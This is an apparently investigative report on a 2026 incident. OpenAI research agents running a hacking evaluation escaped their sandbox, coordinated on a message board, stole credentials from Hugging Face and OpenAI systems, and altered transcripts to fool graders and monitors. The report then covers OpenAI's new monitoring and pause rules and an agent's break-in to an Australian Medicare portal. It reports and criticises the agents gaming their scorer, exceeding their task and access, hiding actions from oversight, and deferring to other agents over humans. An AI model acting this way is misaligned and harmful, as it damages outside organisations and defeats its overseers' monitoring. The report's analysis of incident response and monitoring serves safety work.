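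### July 19–20: an alert about OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI discovered its role because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, the cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, as they had on June 27, but this time they decided to stop the evaluation. They began ending the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

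The agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's systems in that interval. They used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They then broke out of their container, a program's walled-off space on a shared machine, and took control of the machine. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account on Artifactory. If the responders had ended the runs within an hour of the alert, they would probably have prevented most of this.

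Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model, which had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators. The key material was still there because nobody knew the attack had happened.

At this stage the responders still saw no connection to Hugging Face. In the early hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They also went through files from the account on the storage platform and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face also recognised the storage account and the address of OpenAI's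 Artifactory, and each company now had evidence that the other needed.

OpenAI made the connection within about a day of the July 19 alert. By then, 55 days had passed since the events of May 26, 23 days since the June 27 alert and nine days since the first compromise of Hugging Face. The last step was quick because the responders told another company about leaked credentials before they knew how they had leaked. It would have taken longer to get a complete account of the incident if they had waited for one before contacting anyone.

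### Containment, and the checkpoint that OpenAI missed

After the link was established, teams from across the company joined the response and reported regularly to executives. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. On July 20, it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the part of its research environment where the agents worked. It also temporarily cut off all outbound network access from that environment and began rebuilding the compromised machines.

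Dealing with the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference (the ordinary running of a model) for the research model and other models derived from it. On July 29, staff found another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights from some stage of training) from the same family still in use and shut it down. That checkpoint had received little traffic.

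OpenAI found the checkpoint six days after the reported shutdown of the whole family and nine days after learning what these models had done. OpenAI does not say who was using it, and there is no sign that it caused harm. However, the discovery shows that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its models were running. For a research model, the kind of access record the 2023 proposal recommended would have to cover every saved checkpoint and derived model, and a model in training produces new ones all the time.

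OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It now decides case by case which work may restart. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations were not cleared automatically. This was more cautious than the two-day pause in early July.

### What three outside investigators found

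OpenAI invited in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

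The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the code that counts as a correct answer to any task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained this way, so they set out to fool it. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to find answers. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

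Wijk and colleagues also used a model to search all of the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. They found three to six real examples, but none of those agents tried to do so. One agent noted that reporting exposed credentials was not part of its task. Another found evidence of a serious security breach, wondered whether it could notify someone, and dropped the idea with the words "No user." Sometimes agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One agent saw a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment.

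Agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. An agent like that could have given the earliest warning from inside the attack. The investigators point out that such agents never searched for a way to report, so giving them a channel might not have been enough. But a channel would be easy to add, and a single report on July 11 could have reached OpenAI eight days before the alert it eventually acted on.

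Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained altered results, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements could both be true if OpenAI was describing other attempts, or if its monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. Anyone triaging an incident from these logs would need to know which explanation is correct.

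### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all of the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigators saw only one from before the Artifactory rebuild. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, about the models involved, their instructions, reasoning and cooperation, and the role of the test. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its response, so no outsider has checked any of the escalation decisions. What the public knows about the May sighting, the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

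The investigators also had to use AI for most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had played a small part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, though they saw no specific sign of this. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A company's own responders would have the same amount of text to read and much less time.

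OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices.

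Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms should not count as independent. They thought the team was too small, the scope was too narrow, and investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for access to the next incident cannot be fully free to criticise it. One suggested the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, as a better standard.

The investigators stand by their conclusions and call the arrangement an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them more access than the single two-day visit it had first agreed to. After the second visit, a check showed that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' messages about the attack, so OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set that covered over 90% of activity on the board. The extra visits partly answer the complaint about access, but the seven questions stayed the same, and none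 of them covered what OpenAI's staff had known or done.

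## OpenAI's rewritten procedure: page, check, pause

OpenAI already had a written plan for AI safety incidents, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) outlines the plan and was published on May 28, two days after agents started using Artifactory to reach the internet. Under the plan, staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams then look for the cause, work out how far the incident extends and contain it if necessary. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective. It also considers whether it has to report the incident to anyone outside the company.

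The outline does not include severity levels, deadlines or a list of people who may stop a run, the things the on-call staff most needed on June 27. The full plan may include all of these, but OpenAI keeps it internal.

Keeping this plan separate from the Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan works well when a human breaks in or a chatbot gives dangerous advice, because it is obvious which plan applies. But when agents take over a package store, both plans apply. A responder who opens a security incident, as OpenAI's staff did on July 5, may follow the cybersecurity plan correctly without contacting the people who study misalignment.

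### Four additions, mostly unfinished

OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report on August 26, concedes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, which goes further than the report's "could have." It also acknowledges that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. Both documents announce changes to the response plan. In the technical report, these changes are a new four-part protocol for misalignment.

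| Addition | What it would settle | Status on August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-based triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, and how to respond at each severity level | In development |
| Misalignment escalation protocol | How staff triage and pass on warnings from monitors and employees | Partly in force: monitors could already page staff |
| Named response teams | Which safety, security and other teams must join a response | Planned |
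| Decision rights | Who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, coordinate notice to affected parties and approve a restart | Planned |

The technical report introduces all four with the words "Changes made", but mostly describes things OpenAI "is developing" or "will" do. Seven weeks after the July 7 restart, OpenAI still had not finished defining who may approve a restart.

The planned triggers cover attempts to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts to bypass another company's security controls. The message board and the internet access in May would both have qualified, so the team that noticed them would have had to escalate them, whatever its members thought the notes meant. For reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or wait until the next run.

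### From a flag to a pause

The part of the procedure that OpenAI had running by August begins with its chain-of-thought monitors, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18. Detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions.

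When the monitoring system flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams then have 30 minutes to check the alert. If they cannot conclusively show that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment.

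The notification period is a goal, and it starts only when the system flags the activity, so an agent may have been misbehaving for some time. The checking period starts when staff are paged. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time, but under OpenAI's wording, a person still has to stop it. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page. Its long-term goal is to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

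### Reversing the burden of proof

The ExploitGym evaluation continued on June 27 because nobody had established that it needed to stop. The new rule requires staff to pause any activity that sets off a severe alert unless someone establishes that the alert was wrong. This matters most when an alert is ambiguous, because a responder who isn't sure what an agent is doing now has a reason to pause it rather than let it run. The rule also protects junior staff, who no longer have to prove that a colleague's experiment is dangerous before interrupting it.

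If this rule had applied on June 27, the responders should have paused the run. The port sweep was real, and finding out that it came from a hacking test explained the alert without making it false. But a responder might argue that the alert was a false positive because hacking is normal in a hacking test, and OpenAI's August accounts don't define "false positive". Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack certain targets, so responders have to know which ones the task allows. The research team can tell them, which is a good reason to page it along with security.

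However, the 30-minute rule may not have covered either of the warnings that staff received before the July outage. OpenAI describes the rule as part of chain-of-thought monitoring, but the June 27 alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and the May warning came from employees who noticed the message board. OpenAI intends its new triggers to cover security signals and its new protocol to cover employees' reports, but it was still developing both in August.

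On July 19, the alert also came from the cybersecurity tool. If responders had followed the rule anyway, they would have paused the evaluation about five hours earlier.

### More monitoring for more critical models

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face. The company now sets a minimum level of monitoring based on the model's capability and whether it has tools.

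| Model | Monitoring required in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | No general requirement announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol or more capable | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools |
| Astra-class | All reinforcement learning, evaluations and other inference that involve tools |

Astra is a later and more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated it as Critical for cybersecurity, meaning able to attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model to which the company gave this designation. OpenAI had added the stricter monitoring requirement on August 7, when it decided that Astra might reach this level. If it had waited for confirmation, some of Astra's work would have stayed outside the requirement for another 25 days.

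These rules use two of the three parts of model criticality, dangerous capabilities and access to tools. They leave out how many people depend on the model, which makes sense for research models that hardly anyone uses. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rules would presumably have covered it. But the requirement applies only after somebody decides that a model is as capable as Sol, and a model becomes more capable during training. A company could avoid this problem by monitoring every run that uses tools, at greater expense. OpenAI had moved in that direction by November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company monitored frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

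OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much compute as running it, although the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a quarter of its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 5% to its total inference compute. A spokesperson said that the cost relates to internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers.

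### An hour is slow for an agent

The July 11 log shows how much an agent can do in the time the procedure allows. At 03:12, an agent prepared a data file designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose secrets. The file went up at 04:35, and three minutes later a server returned internal data, including credentials. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, those credentials were on the agents' message board.

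If a monitor had flagged the disclosure immediately and everyone had then taken all the time allowed, staff would have received the alert at 05:08, four minutes after the credentials reached the board, and the deadline for a pause would have been 05:38. Pausing only the run responsible would no longer have been enough, because any agent that read the board could have used the credentials. Responders would have had to stop every run with access to the board and ask Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

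The procedure is too slow to keep a stolen password from spreading between agents, but a pause at 05:38 could have stopped this attack before it became serious. Agents did not run their first command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, ten and a half hours later.

An earlier flag would have helped more than a faster response. If the monitor had raised the alarm at 03:12, when the agent built the file, the full hour would have ended at 04:12, 23 minutes before the upload. But preparation looks more ambiguous than theft, particularly in a test that asks agents to write attacks, so a monitor sensitive enough to flag it would probably flag a lot of legitimate work too.

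### The load on responders

OpenAI's August accounts don't give the number of alerts or the share that are false, so the figures below are invented. A monitor checks 100,000 agent runs a day. Ten of the runs involve a real violation, and the monitor catches nine. Each page occupies one person from each of the three teams for the full half-hour. For one false alarm in five, the three can't confirm in time that it's false, so they pause a harmless run.

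| Harmless runs that set off a page | False alarms per day | Real violations caught per day | Hours of checking per team per day | Harmless runs paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 54.5 | 20 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 2 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 every five days |

The monitor in the top row wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless runs, but real violations are so rare that more than nine in ten of its pages are false alarms. Each team would need at least three people on duty around the clock to check them. Those people would soon expect every alert to be false, but the rule depends on them taking each one seriously. In the middle row, about half of the pages are real, and one person per team could handle them as long as they didn't all arrive together.

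If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had set off its own alert in July, the alerts would have arrived together, and checking them one at a time would have taken each team 600 hours. Responders would have needed to recognise the alerts as a single incident and stop the whole evaluation. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task.

By November, OpenAI also had a system called the Control Room, which can stop research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so each experiment doesn't need its own off switch. Nearly all of the delay in stopping a workload now comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

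Fully automatic shutdown would avoid most of that delay, but nobody would check for false alarms first. In the top row, all 100 false alarms would then stop a harmless run, compared with 20 when people check them. OpenAI will probably need a much more accurate monitor before researchers accept automatic shutdown for anything but the most severe alerts.

### Would the monitor have given a day's warning?

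OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible given the log. The breach began at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on July 10. By then, agents had regained internet access, rebuilt their message board and taken control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. They also tended to be explicit in their reasoning, so there would have been plenty of evidence for a monitor to detect.

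OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have set off the alert. If it was the internet access just after midnight on July 8, the alert would have come more than three days before the Hugging Face breach. If the alert had come only slightly more than a day before the breach, it would have been too late to stop the agents from entering an application belonging to a customer of the cloud service Modal, which they did about 44 hours before the breach.

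A more serious problem is that OpenAI adjusted the monitor during its investigation, increasing its recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour seen in this incident. The adjusted monitor should do well on the same incident, but that is weak evidence about how it would handle a different one. OpenAI also ran the test itself and published no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the monitor caught the July agents only because it flags almost everything.

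Evidence from outside the company is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

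The monitors also depend on what models write down. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat in its reasoning. In December, OpenAI added that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Monitoring may therefore work least well on the models with the strictest monitoring requirements.

OpenAI's claim is also only about the page, not how people would respond to it. The June 27 responders had a warning too, and they let the evaluation continue. A day's warning would have helped only if the people who received it had paused the run, so the 30-minute rule matters at least as much as the monitor.

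### The procedure on trial

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that it had earlier paused a long-horizon model, which is designed to keep working on a task for a long time. That pause came before the August announcements, so it shows that OpenAI could pause a model without the new rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule works.

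Immediately after discovering the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. On August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These decisions affected whole research programmes and were made over days or weeks, so they reveal little about what happens in the half-hour after a page.

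The September 20 incident is a better test of the procedure. A research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. One of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot while working on a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models on October 1. It announced the restart on October 23.

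Those dates imply that the pause began on the day of the incident. In May, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI had left the route open for weeks. This time, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training within a day, so it now treats this kind of signal much more seriously. To judge the 30-minute rule, outsiders would need to know when the model got online, when a monitor or a person noticed, and when somebody stopped the run, none of which the length of the pause reveals.

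OpenAI also approached the restart differently. In early July, it repaired the known flaw and resumed cybersecurity evaluations within two days. In September, it had teams of agents attack its research environments to look for undiscovered flaws. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

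This was a much better basis for a restart, since the July repair had failed when agents found a different route. But it did not prove that the environment was secure. OpenAI reported that its test agents had found no easy way to get online unnoticed by its monitors, so a difficult way may still exist. OpenAI also says that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Both give a company a reason to apply a lower standard to the next restart.

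### Who oversees the responders

A committee can't meet in the 30 minutes after a page, so the responders have to make the initial decision themselves. Two bodies oversee the wider system. The Safety Advisory Group assesses frontier models' capabilities and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, provides oversight from outside management. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face incident.

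In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board committee, so OpenAI doesn't promise that either body will examine every decision.

The advisory group could be most useful for noticing patterns. A responder usually sees a single alert, while a group that had heard about the message board in May, the port sweep in June and the outage in July might have realised they were connected. To make those connections, the group has to be told about events that seem minor at the time. OpenAI could write this into its severity-based triggers, for example by requiring a report to the group whenever a behaviour returns after a repair.

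Who does the work under these bodies is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI says the team still exists. This matters for incident response because the head of preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

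### Revisions since August

OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which defines capability thresholds such as Critical and the safeguards they require. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way. In early December, the latest published version still appeared to be OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15. OpenAI has introduced some new requirements ahead of the rewrite, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

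OpenAI has to present any material change to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to the board committee and publish an explanation within 30 days. It has made no similar commitment for its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to tell them when the new decision rights are in force.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a broader standard for the industry. Under their December proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether the developer can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman did not settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

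## The Medicare portal breach: from internal finding to the government affected

When OpenAI announced its new response procedure on August 26, it had not yet decided who would coordinate notice to affected parties. By then, its security team had known for two weeks that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures on the country's universal healthcare system. OpenAI took another 15 days to tell anyone in Australia. Services Australia, the federal agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site.

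### What the agents did

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. The portal repeatedly rejected its requests until the agent found a way to run commands on the server.

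OpenAI later found that its agents had also used three other Australian government systems in ways it had not intended.

| System | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime map and received configuration data and operational logs |
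| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to be public, and failed to get past access controls |

OpenAI has found no evidence that the agents reached anyone's medical records. The Medicare breach would still be level 1 in the grid at the start of this report, because the agent entered someone else's system. The failed attempts at the Institute would be level 2. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the incidents as "entirely normal" interactions. That description is hard to reconcile with a later report by the Australian broadcaster ABC that hundreds of agents had tried various tactics on the Institute's data for almost a week.

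### Where the 96 days went

Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, presented to parliament on November 23 at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, ten hours ahead of Universal Time, so some accounts date the breach to June 18.

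| From | To | Interval | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m.: agent enters the portal | August 12: OpenAI has documented the breach | 54 days | OpenAI's, though Services Australia missed the break-in too |
| August 12 | September 10, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days | OpenAI's |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | September 11, 2:12 p.m.: staff find the email | 35.5 hours | Services Australia's, though OpenAI chose the inbox |
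| September 11 | September 15: staff confirm the flaw | 4 days | Services Australia's |
| September 15 | September 19: the Prime Minister's office and national cyber bodies have been told | 4 days | The government's |
| September 19 | September 23: the Prime Minister tells the public | 4 days | The government's |

OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs only after it discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. So nobody was looking for a breach like this one during the first 31 of the 54 days. The search then took about 23 days to find the Medicare case, which seems reasonable for a review of billions of runs.

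The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI had a written record of the breach on August 12, and the news had reached the Prime Minister's office by September 19, 38 days later. OpenAI was responsible for the first 29 of those days and the Australian government for the rest.

Sources disagree about when OpenAI discovered the breach. Cybernews gives August 11, while OpenAI's statement gives mid-August. The tabled emails show only that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, so someone may have noticed it earlier. Time zones could explain the one-day difference, since the evening of August 11 in California is August 12 in Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both mid-August and July. A July discovery would mean OpenAI waited at least 41 days to tell Services Australia, but it would contradict OpenAI's statement.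 The article may have confused the discovery with the start of the review.

### A break-in reported as a vulnerability

OpenAI emailed the address Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. The security team wrote that it had identified a "security vulnerability" while reviewing its models' activity. It said a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, had read parts of internal files and settings, and had created a small test file. The team recommended that Services Australia investigate the vulnerability and offered a briefing.

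A careful reader could work out from this that OpenAI's model had entered the server. But the company had reported the event as a vulnerability, which is normally what a researcher does after noticing a weakness that the owner should fix. The recipient of such a report checks that the weakness is real and decides how soon to fix it. After a break-in, the owner also has to find out what the intruder took, whether it left anything behind, which passwords to replace and who else to tell.

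In July, OpenAI had sent JFrog a vulnerability report about the flaw in Artifactory. That was suitable because JFrog makes the software and needed to fix it. Services Australia also had a flaw to fix, but the company emailing it had intruded into its systems. Its staff began by testing whether the vulnerability was valid, as the company had invited them to do in the email.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that staff chose the recipient because they saw the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In retrospect, he thought OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials. Security staff had apparently handled the finding as security work throughout, and nobody responsible for government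 relations had redirected it.

The email may also have misled Services Australia about how much it had to do. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in the statement that IT-Online quoted. If the agency had relied on the email, it would have had less reason to replace the credentials.

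Kwon told the committee he didn't think staff had used AI to draft OpenAI's email, but said he would check. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that Guardian Australia then learned OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, including word choice and formatting. People reviewed and sent the final version. They were responsible for the decision to send it to a public inbox, which matters more than the use of AI.

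### What a suitable notice would contain

OpenAI could have sent something like this invented notice on August 12:

> Subject: An OpenAI agent broke into your Medicare statistics server
>
> Early on June 19, an AI agent we were training ran commands on your Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without permission. We have just discovered this, and the agent is no longer running. It read internal files and wrote at least one file to the server. We don't yet know whether it took credentials, so please replace any stored there. We have found no sign that it reached patient records, but we are still checking. The flaw it used may still be open. We attach instructions for reproducing it and a log of the agent's commands, with times and network addresses. Please preserve your server logs from June. We are phoning your security operations centre now. Our incident lead will answer questions at any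 hour on the number below and will update you by noon tomorrow. We have also told the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

The subject line may be the most useful part of the notice, because whoever opens the inbox can see immediately that the message is about an intrusion and is urgent. The notice also separates what OpenAI knows from what it is still checking, so the company can send it before the investigation is finished.

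The phone call matters as much as the text. Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, so somebody could have answered at 2:42 a.m. The Australian Cyber Security Centre needs the same technical details because it can check whether other agencies have the same flaw. An OpenAI executive should also call the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the responsible minister's office, since a foreign company's agent has entered a government server. Those officials need a plain summary that leaves out instructions for exploiting an unpatched flaw. If the website belongs to a state government, OpenAI should also tell that state's cyber security agency.

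### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organisations. This reason has some merit. The agent had acted two months earlier, so waiting a few more days would not let it do more damage, and a mistaken report of a break-in could cause alarm and waste the agency's time.

OpenAI also had many such cases to handle. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If each case took one employee two working days to check and write up, a team of ten would need four weeks for 100 cases, about as long as Services Australia waited. But a company with a backlog can still handle the worst cases first, and an agent running commands on a government health server should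 have been near the top of the list.

The strongest argument against waiting is that the flaw was still there, as Services Australia confirmed in mid-September. Anyone else who found it could therefore have used it during the 29 days when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not. Kwon himself called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The extra time also did not produce an accurate notice, given what OpenAI later disclosed about the credentials.

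Kwon said the delay was partly because the situation was new, and that OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". But OpenAI's responders had already acted on partial information on July 20, when they warned Hugging Face about leaked credentials. Twenty-three days later, OpenAI had the Medicare finding on record but waited to inform the affected government.

### The Australian government's delays

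The email arrived early on a Thursday. Services Australia's cyber security team found it on Friday afternoon during what the tabled documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. If staff had checked every 24 hours, they would have found it by early Friday morning, so either somebody overlooked it or the checks were more than 24 hours apart.

The team began triage that afternoon, but initial validation started only on Monday, September 14. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, then gave other technology executives their first warning of "a potential vulnerability", and analysts worked through the night. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Staff had already started repairs.

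Services Australia was right to check the report, and it strengthened its defences before it had full confirmation, but it should not have kept the matter among its own technology staff while it checked. OpenAI had written that its model had already run instructions on the server, which was enough to justify a call to the national cyber agency on Friday. According to Lupa.cz's *AI agent OpenAI pronikl k neveřejným datům na vládním webu*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Services Australia informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after the email. A rule requiring staff to escalate any report that an outsider had run commands on a government server would have saved most of that time.

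The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. By then, OpenAI's choice of inbox no longer explained the delay, because the agency had confirmed the flaw four days earlier and knew which company's model had exploited it.

Services Australia also failed to notice the break-in itself. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He urged Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. That advice suits OpenAI, whose agent broke in, but it is also good advice, because someone with worse intentions could have used the same flaw and would not have reported it.

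Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending a United Nations meeting. In the four days before the announcement, government staff worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach before they were ready. A short delay before a public announcement can be useful if staff need time to repair a flaw or check what an intruder took. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. He was right about OpenAI, but his own government had taken nine days to pass the same news to his office.

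### The October hearing

A Senate committee cancelled a hearing planned for October 1 after OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives at short notice. On October 6, Kwon appeared before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he opened with an apology and that Sam Altman had declined to attend. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

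Altman had met Deputy Prime Minister Marles in person on September 1, five weeks before his absence. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach at least 20 days before the meeting, and the company emailed Services Australia nine days after it. HotNews.ro reported that critics thought OpenAI should have raised the breach at the meeting.

It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach. If he did, he missed an easy opportunity to tell the government at a high level. If he didn't, OpenAI had gone almost three weeks without telling its own chief executive about a break-in at a foreign government's health service. Kwon's admission that internal communication about the breach "could have been much better" makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI could prevent a repeat by requiring staff to check for open incidents involving a country before an executive meets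 its government.

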